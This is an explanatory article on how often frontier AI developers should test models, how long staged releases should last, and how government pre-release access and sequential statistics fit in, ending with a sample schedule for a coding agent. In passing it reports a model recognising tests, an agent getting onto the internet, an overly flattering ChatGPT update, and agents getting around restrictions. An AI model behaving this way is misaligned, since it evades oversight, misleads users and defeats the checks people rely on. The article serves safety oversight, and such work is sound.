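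According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or public deployment. They call on developers to track how often a model recognises tests and to set levels at which this would block further progress. OpenAI described full safety cases as an aspiration in September, but by 18 November it listed them among the processes it had introduced. It said the new requirements were slowing its releases.

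Anthropic's trigger for internal use is partly a delay. Its *Risk Report* (2026), from August, covers a review process before internal deployment and includes notes on unreleased models. In November the company added a 14-day wait before its staff can use a newly trained model to research future ones, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. How useful the wait is depends on what the company does during it. If it ran 20,000 test tasks a day, 14 days would give it a 95% chance of seeing a fault that occurs once in about 93,000 tasks.

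OpenAI's governance framework gives three examples of material changes: further training that makes the model more capable, new uses or connections that increase the risk, and a serious incident. It also allows lighter tests "from time to time", for instance after an update, but doesn't set a frequency.

Such open wording is common. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18% and the highest was 34%. Most companies used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps such as pausing development. The scores measure written commitments, so a company may test more often than it promises.

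METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an early comparison of three companies' policies, found that they typically scheduled tests before deployment, during training and after deployment. Even a precise rule can leave the timing of tests open. Under a Google DeepMind rule quoted in *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a comparison from 2025, bodies such as the company's AGI Safety Council review and approve a response plan when a model reaches an alert threshold. The rule helps only if somebody tests the model soon after it reaches the threshold.

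California's SB 53 and the EU code rely heavily on these company frameworks. Stelling and colleagues explain that SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that also covers internal use, and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of the framework. Developers who sign the EU code give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) supports California's approach because companies have much of the expertise and governments need evidence before they write stricter rules. But a company can hardly be fined for missing a test interval that its framework doesn't specify.

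### Early access for governments

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It provides for a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are covered, based on their hacking ability in classified tests. The order doesn't authorise any compulsory licence or approval.

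The 30 days come before the developer releases the model to other "trusted partners", which may be well before the public gets it. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* says the review takes place before public release, so a developer who relied on that summary could start too late. Taft also reports that the White House first proposed 90 days. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advises developers to consider whether their release timelines should allow for the access period. The access period needn't add a full month if the developer runs its own final tests at the same time.

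The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the agency could catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres act as independent assessors. This would take extra time, though the centres already have secure facilities and contracts with the Defense Department.

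The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, has separate testing agreements with five companies, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026, and Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier agreements. Edwards (2026) reports in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* that the new agreements allow tests before release and after deployment. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, and developers often supplied models with reduced safeguards or none. If CAISI also tests the deployed product, it can compare the results to estimate the safeguards' effect.

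The UK's AI Security Institute also tested GPT-6 Astra before release. When two governments want to test the same model, they can do so at the same time or take turns. Taking turns could add weeks, and the developer may have changed the model before the second institute begins. Testing at the same time on different tasks avoids both problems and provides an independent check of each result.

### How long to wait between tests

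None of these rules shows whether three months or six is a safe interval. A developer can estimate one by comparing how fast its models are improving with how long it needs to react:

interval = margin × doubling time − testing time − response time

The margin is the number of times the model's capability would have to double to reach a dangerous level. "Capability" means any measure that can double, such as the length of the tasks an agent can complete. Suppose capability doubles every four months, the margin is one doubling, and the developer needs a month to test and another to respond. The model could become dangerous in four months, and testing and responding take two of those, so the longest safe interval between tests is two months.

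The developer has to recalculate after every test. If the model improves as expected, the margin at the next test will be half a doubling, which is worth two months. That is only enough time to finish the test and respond, so waiting for another test would leave too little time. If the model improves by only a quarter of a doubling, the remaining margin is worth three months and the developer can wait one more month.

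With a month each for testing and response, the longest intervals would be:

| Doubling time | Margin of one doubling | Margin of two doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | No time to wait | 2 months |
| 3 months | 1 month | 4 months |
| 4 months | 2 months | 6 months |
| 7 months | 5 months | 12 months |

When capability doubles every four months, testing every six months is safe only if the model starts at no more than a quarter of the dangerous level.

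A month is a reasonable guess for how long a developer takes to respond to a problem. Stopping a model can be quick. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. OpenAI says its Control Room system can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of staff ordering a stop. Correcting the problem takes much longer. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days after an agent got onto the internet on 20 September, and it had paused some training for two weeks in the summer. Anthropic gave itself six extra weeks for safety work in November, although it wasn't responding to a particular incident.

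The doubling time is much less certain, partly because it depends on the measure. On OpenAI's test with recent browser flaws, the success rate rose from 31.5% with GPT-6 Astra to 53.5% with GPT-6.2 Astra, released 75 days later. At that pace, the success rate would double in about 3.2 months, though it can't exceed 100%. Analysts often avoid that limit by using the odds, the ratio of successes to failures. The odds rose from 0.46 to 1.15, which gives a doubling time of 1.9 months. The same two scores therefore allow an interval of about five weeks if measured by success rate, but none if measured by odds. Two models are also too few to establish a trend.

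The margin is also uncertain. OpenAI's governance framework treats the result of a single effort to draw out a model's capabilities as a lower bound, because better tools and methods may reveal more later. If these could add half a doubling to the measured capability, an apparent margin of one doubling is actually half a doubling, and the two-month interval shrinks to zero.

Capability may also rise in jumps. An average doubling time of four months could mean a fourfold jump every eight months, when a new model finishes training. Tests between jumps would find no change, and the next jump would use up the whole margin. The calendar should therefore set only the longest time allowed between tests, with extra tests whenever compute doubles or a new checkpoint looks unusually capable.

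### How long a stage should last

A stage of a release has to last long enough for the faults that matter to appear. By the rule of three, seeing at least one failure with 95% probability takes about 3 divided by the failure rate in uses. Dividing by the number of uses per day, and allowing for failures that nobody notices, gives

days = 3 / (failure rate × uses per day × share of failures detected)

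For a product with 20,000 uses a day, the results are:

| Failure rate | All failures detected | Half detected | One in ten detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.5 days | 3 days | 15 days |
| 1 in 1 million | 150 days | 300 days | 1,500 days |
| 1 in 10 million | 1,500 days | 3,000 days | 15,000 days |

Better monitoring can shorten a stage as much as adding users can, without exposing more people to the model. But Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's expanded monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

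Even with perfect detection, a developer would wait more than four years to see a failure that occurs once in 10 million uses, and would have replaced the model many times by then. In a two-month stage, the developer could expect to see only failures more common than about 1 in 400,000, so it would still need hostile testing to find rarer ones.

The formula assumes that failures are spread evenly among users. Suppose instead that one customer in 2,000 has an unusual computer setup, and that an agent fails only for them, in a fifth of their tasks. The overall failure rate is still 1 in 10,000. But a stage with 1,000 customers has about a 61% chance of including nobody with that setup, however long it lasts. The developer would need about 6,000 customers for a 95% chance of including at least one with it.

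Some failures also take time to notice. If a coding agent introduces a fault that customers usually notice a week later, the developer should wait a week beyond the 1.5 days before deciding. Measuring a failure rate takes even longer, because a standard error of 10% of the rate requires about 100 observed failures, or 50 days of use at a failure rate of 1 in 10,000.

### Looking at the results early

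Few developers would wait until the end of a stage to look at the data, and they shouldn't if users might be suffering harm. But repeated looks increase the risk of a false alarm, because each is another opportunity for a difference to appear by chance. Suppose a new version is exactly as reliable as the old one, and the company compares them after each fifth of the data, using the usual 5% threshold. The risk of at least one false alarm is then about 14%. It would be 23% if the five looks were independent, but they overlap because each includes all the earlier data.

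Sequential designs correct for repeated looks at the data by using a stricter threshold at each one. The Pocock design uses the same threshold at every look, while the O'Brien–Fleming design starts with an extremely strict threshold and ends with one close to 5%. Both keep the total risk of a false alarm at 5%.

| Look | Total false-alarm risk without correction | Pocock threshold | O'Brien–Fleming threshold |
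|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 1.6% | 0.0005% |
| 2 | 8.3% | 1.6% | 0.13% |
| 3 | 10.7% | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 12.6% | 1.6% | 2.3% |
| 5 | 14.2% | 1.6% | 4.1% |

The Pocock design suits a release better when early harm is the main worry, because the developer can stop sooner. However, its final look is stricter, so the developer may miss a small difference that the other design would detect. If the developer can't fix the dates of the looks in advance, it can use an alpha-spending function, which sets how much of the 5% the developer may use by the time it has collected a given share of the data.

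A developer can use the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, to count rare failures and check the results after every use. The developer chooses an acceptable failure rate and an unacceptable one, say 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000. After each use, it calculates how probable the record so far would be under each rate, and it stops testing when the record is 19 times as probable under one rate as under the other. This keeps the risk of rejecting an acceptable model, and of passing an unacceptable one, to about 5% each.

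With these rates, the developer can move to the next stage after about 32,700 uses without a failure. Each failure adds about 25,600 uses to that requirement. The developer should stop the release if it sees two failures within the first 18,500 uses or three within the first 44,000.

Corrections for repeated looks reduce the risk of stopping a good model by chance. They are unsuitable for a harm that the developer can't tolerate even once, such as the deletion of a customer's only copy of a database. One confirmed case of such a harm should be enough to stop the stage.

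A developer can also fool itself by restarting the count after each failure. Suppose it requires 30,000 consecutive uses without a failure. A model that fails once in 10,000 uses has only a 5% chance of passing on the first attempt, but it is certain to pass eventually if testing continues. On average this takes about 191,000 uses, or less than ten days at 20,000 a day, and the model fails about 19 times before it passes.

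The developer can legitimately restart the test after a real correction, but some corrections don't work. It could limit itself to three attempts and require about 41,000 clean uses in each, which would keep the total risk of passing a model whose corrections failed to about 5%.

### A schedule for a coding agent

Suppose a company is training a new model for an agent that fixes bugs in customers' software. The company assumes a four-month doubling time and starts with a margin of one doubling. On day 0 it freezes a candidate for release, after which it must record any change to the model, its tools or its safeguards as a new version.

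| Time | Test | Tester | Data to keep | Stop if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| During training, at least every two months and at every doubling of compute | Coding and hacking tasks with safeguards off, in a sealed network | The company's evaluation team | Checkpoint, tools, number of attempts and result for each task | The margin falls to half a doubling, or nobody can rule out a severe alert within 30 minutes |
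| Days 1–10 | Final capability tests, then a simulation of old coding tasks with safeguards on | A company team that didn't train the model | Separate scores for each safeguard setting, forecasts, and a working copy of the simulator | A score misses its minimum, or serious faults are clearly more common than with the old agent |
| Days 1–30 | Withheld tasks and red teaming, with safeguards off and on | A government institute or another outside tester | The outsiders' own records, with the exact version tested | The tester finds a dangerous ability or a way around the safeguards that the company can't block |
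| Days 11–30 | Real work that staff can undo, with more permissions each week | 200 employees, while a separate team reads the alerts | Every action, and the permissions in force at the time | The agent gets around a restriction |
| Days 31–44 | Ordinary use by 6,000 randomly chosen customers | Customers, with monitoring by the company | Actions, alerts, complaints and later repairs | The failure count crosses the sequential limit, or one customer suffers irreversible harm |
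| From day 45 | Wide release, with new withheld tasks every two months | The company, with outside checks on a sample | The mix of requests and the failure rate for each kind | A serious incident occurs, or a failure rate exceeds its agreed limit |

The company's own capability tests finish before employees start using the agent. The outside tests continue during internal use, which the company can still stop easily, and they fit within the executive order's 30 days.

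In *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) recommend recording the agent's actions in versioned logs that let testers reproduce a run, with personal details removed where necessary.

The two weeks of limited release follow from the earlier calculations. The 6,000 customers together give the agent 20,000 tasks a day. The company wants to know whether the agent damages files in more than 1 in 10,000 tasks. It expects its monitors to catch half the cases, so all the limits in the sequential test double. The company needs 65,400 tasks without a detected failure, which takes 3.3 days, and each detected failure adds another 2.6 days. It stops after two detected failures in the first 37,000 tasks or three in the first 88,000. Adding a week for late complaints brings the total to about 10 days with no detected failures or 13 days with one.

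A change to the agent doesn't always mean starting again:

| Change | What to repeat | What the company can keep |
|---|---|---|
| Further training | All the tests from day 1, with a new failure count | The test tasks, and the record of what customers ask for |
| A new tool or permission, such as internet access | Capability tests with the tool, red teaming, simulation, internal use and a limited release | Scores for tasks that don't involve the tool |
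| A new filter or new standing instructions | Red teaming with safeguards on, simulation and a short limited release | Capability scores with safeguards off |
| A new group of customers | A limited release to that group | Capability scores, and failure rates for requests that both groups make |
| A serious incident without any change to the agent | Tests of the behaviour involved and a new estimate of the margin | Results that the incident doesn't call into question |

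The team that made a change shouldn't decide alone which row applies, because it has an incentive to choose the one with the shortest tests. When the company makes several small changes together, it also has to test the combined version, as shown by OpenAI's April 2025 update, which made ChatGPT overly flattering.
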